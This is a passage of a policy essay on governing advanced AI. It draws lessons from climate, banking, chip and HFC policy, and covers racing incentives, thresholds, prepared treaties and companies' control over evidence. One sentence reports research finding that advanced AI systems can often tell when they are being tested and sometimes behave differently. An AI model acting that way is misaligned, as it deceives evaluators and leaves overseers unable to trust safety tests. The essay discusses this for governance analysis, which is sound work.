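The reply is that it depends on what people are alarmed about. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to stop building superintelligence. A simple example shows when this might happen. Suppose that being first is worth 10 to the winning country, but there is a probability *p* that nobody can control the system, which would cost both countries 100. If a country's rival holds back, racing is worth:

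(1 − *p*) × 10 − *p* × 100 = 10 − 110*p*

This is positive only if *p* is below 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. A government that puts the risk at 5 per cent would gain by breaking an agreement to hold back. One that puts it at 20 per cent would keep the agreement as long as its rival did. Governments that are more worried about losing control therefore have more reason to hold back. But if a government fears its rival enough to value victory at 50 instead of 10, it would gain by racing at any risk below one in three.

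The agreement also has to be verifiable. If the rival is racing anyway, even a frightened government may race too, because holding back would not remove the danger.

Institutions also take years to build, and alarm fades in the meantime. Farrand's *Promising security, delivering dependency* describes this problem in the EU's semiconductor policy. European leaders presented access to chips as a matter of survival, but building up production takes years. An AI inspectorate would also need time to hire specialists and develop reliable tests. An emergency can speed up such work when people already know what to build, as it did with Germany's gas terminal in 2022, but nobody yet knows how to test reliably whether a superintelligence is safe.

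Patience is harder to defend for AI than for climate change. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* said in 2023 that there was still time to prepare because the really serious risks were in the medium and long term. By September 2026, Amodei was warning of disaster within a year. Even if he is exaggerating, few people now expect to have the fifty years that solar power needed.

The banking rules suggest that governments can combine the two approaches. A crisis persuaded them to adopt stricter capital requirements, and once regulators were enforcing those requirements as ordinary work, the alarm was no longer needed.

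### Agreeing on thresholds in advance

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to agree on "red lines" before a crisis, with measures that start automatically when someone crosses one. They point to banking, where regulators score the largest banks, supervise those above a certain score more closely, and require them to hold more capital.

The obvious objection is that nobody knows at what point AI becomes dangerous. The climate campaigner regrets that the movement presented 1.5°C as the single point beyond which disaster follows, since climate science describes many thresholds at different temperatures. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain why the cause was not lost.

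A rule can work without marking the exact point of danger. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is arbitrary, but it slows traffic because drivers who break it can expect a fine. The 1.5°C goal was weak mainly because no government faced a penalty when the world missed it. AI thresholds would probably fail for the same reason if companies could rewrite them, as they can now.

Limits on AI could also fail because the measure they use goes out of date. Suppose a treaty bans training above a certain amount of computing, and better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. After three years, a company could use one twenty-seventh of the limit to build a model as capable as the smallest one the treaty originally banned. Testing abilities directly would avoid this problem, but Rendall and colleagues note that advanced systems can often tell when they are being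 tested and sometimes behave differently.

The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) suggests a cap with tradable permits. It cites the EU Emissions Trading System, under which emissions have fallen by about 47 per cent, although the carbon price caused only part of that fall.

Permit trading also suits carbon better than AI. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, so only the total matters. With AI, a single uncontrolled system could cause a catastrophe, even if every company stayed within its permits.

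### Preparing measures before a crisis

Perlo recommends drafting agreements now, so that governments do not have to start from nothing in an emergency. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend the same, and also propose hotlines between governments, emergency powers with legal limits, and ways to shut down a model quickly.

Their example of a ready-made treaty is the Kigali Amendment on HFCs, which the United States helped draft years before other countries were ready to agree. The amendment illustrates preparation well but crisis response poorly, because no crisis preceded it. Countries first proposed such an amendment in 2009 and adopted it in 2016, by which time workable substitutes existed.

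Prepared measures would help little if the crisis divided the major powers. If a Chinese system damaged American power grids, Congress might be more likely to fund a faster American programme than to approve a joint limit. People who want to speed up AI can also have plans ready. When Russia cut off Europe's gas, governments turned to coal stations and gas terminals as well as energy saving.

A treaty can also fail in domestic politics. Perlo blames the Kyoto negotiators for misjudging what American politicians would ratify, given that China had no limits under the protocol. If the first serious AI crisis is a complete loss of control, nobody may be left in a position to use any plans made for a crisis.

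### Protecting the evidence

Casper and colleagues warn that calls for more evidence can become a way to delay AI regulation, as they did with tobacco and fossil fuels. To show the resemblance, they print three unattributed claims that the evidence is too weak to justify action. One is by a doctor defending tobacco in 1965, one is by a climate sceptic in 1990, and one is from a 2024 letter opposing a Californian AI bill.

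The resemblance is striking, but it does not prove that the people behind the statements had similar motives, because anyone who sincerely considers the evidence weak would say much the same. Evidence of catastrophic danger from AI was also weaker in 2024 than evidence of harm from smoking was in 1965. Casper and colleagues themselves caution against treating everyone who asks for evidence as a single group.

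Their concern about conflicts of interest is better supported. They found that a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose the business affiliations of five of its seventeen authors. They propose laws that would produce evidence, for example by requiring companies to document risks and report incidents. California has moved in this direction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the AI bill in 2024, saying that rules must rest on "empirical evidence and science", and a year later signed the reporting law now in force.

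Companies' influence over the evidence of danger may matter more for AI than it did for climate change. Exxon's scientists knew roughly what government scientists knew, and independent researchers could study the same atmosphere. AI companies hold most of the information about what their systems can do and how they fail, so they can withhold evidence instead of disputing it.

Independent assessors would therefore need a legal right to access the companies' systems, because if they relied on permission, they might soften their findings to keep it. Governments can apply pressure too. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the report of a workshop on AI risk, warns that the IPCC's need for consensus has made it vulnerable to governments that prefer cautious estimates, and that an AI panel would face similar pressure. A panel that does not need governments to approve its summary, such as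 the one behind the International AI Safety Report, is better protected from this pressure.

Better evidence would also do little to weaken the argument about China, because a minister can accept every finding about the danger and still refuse to slow down alone.
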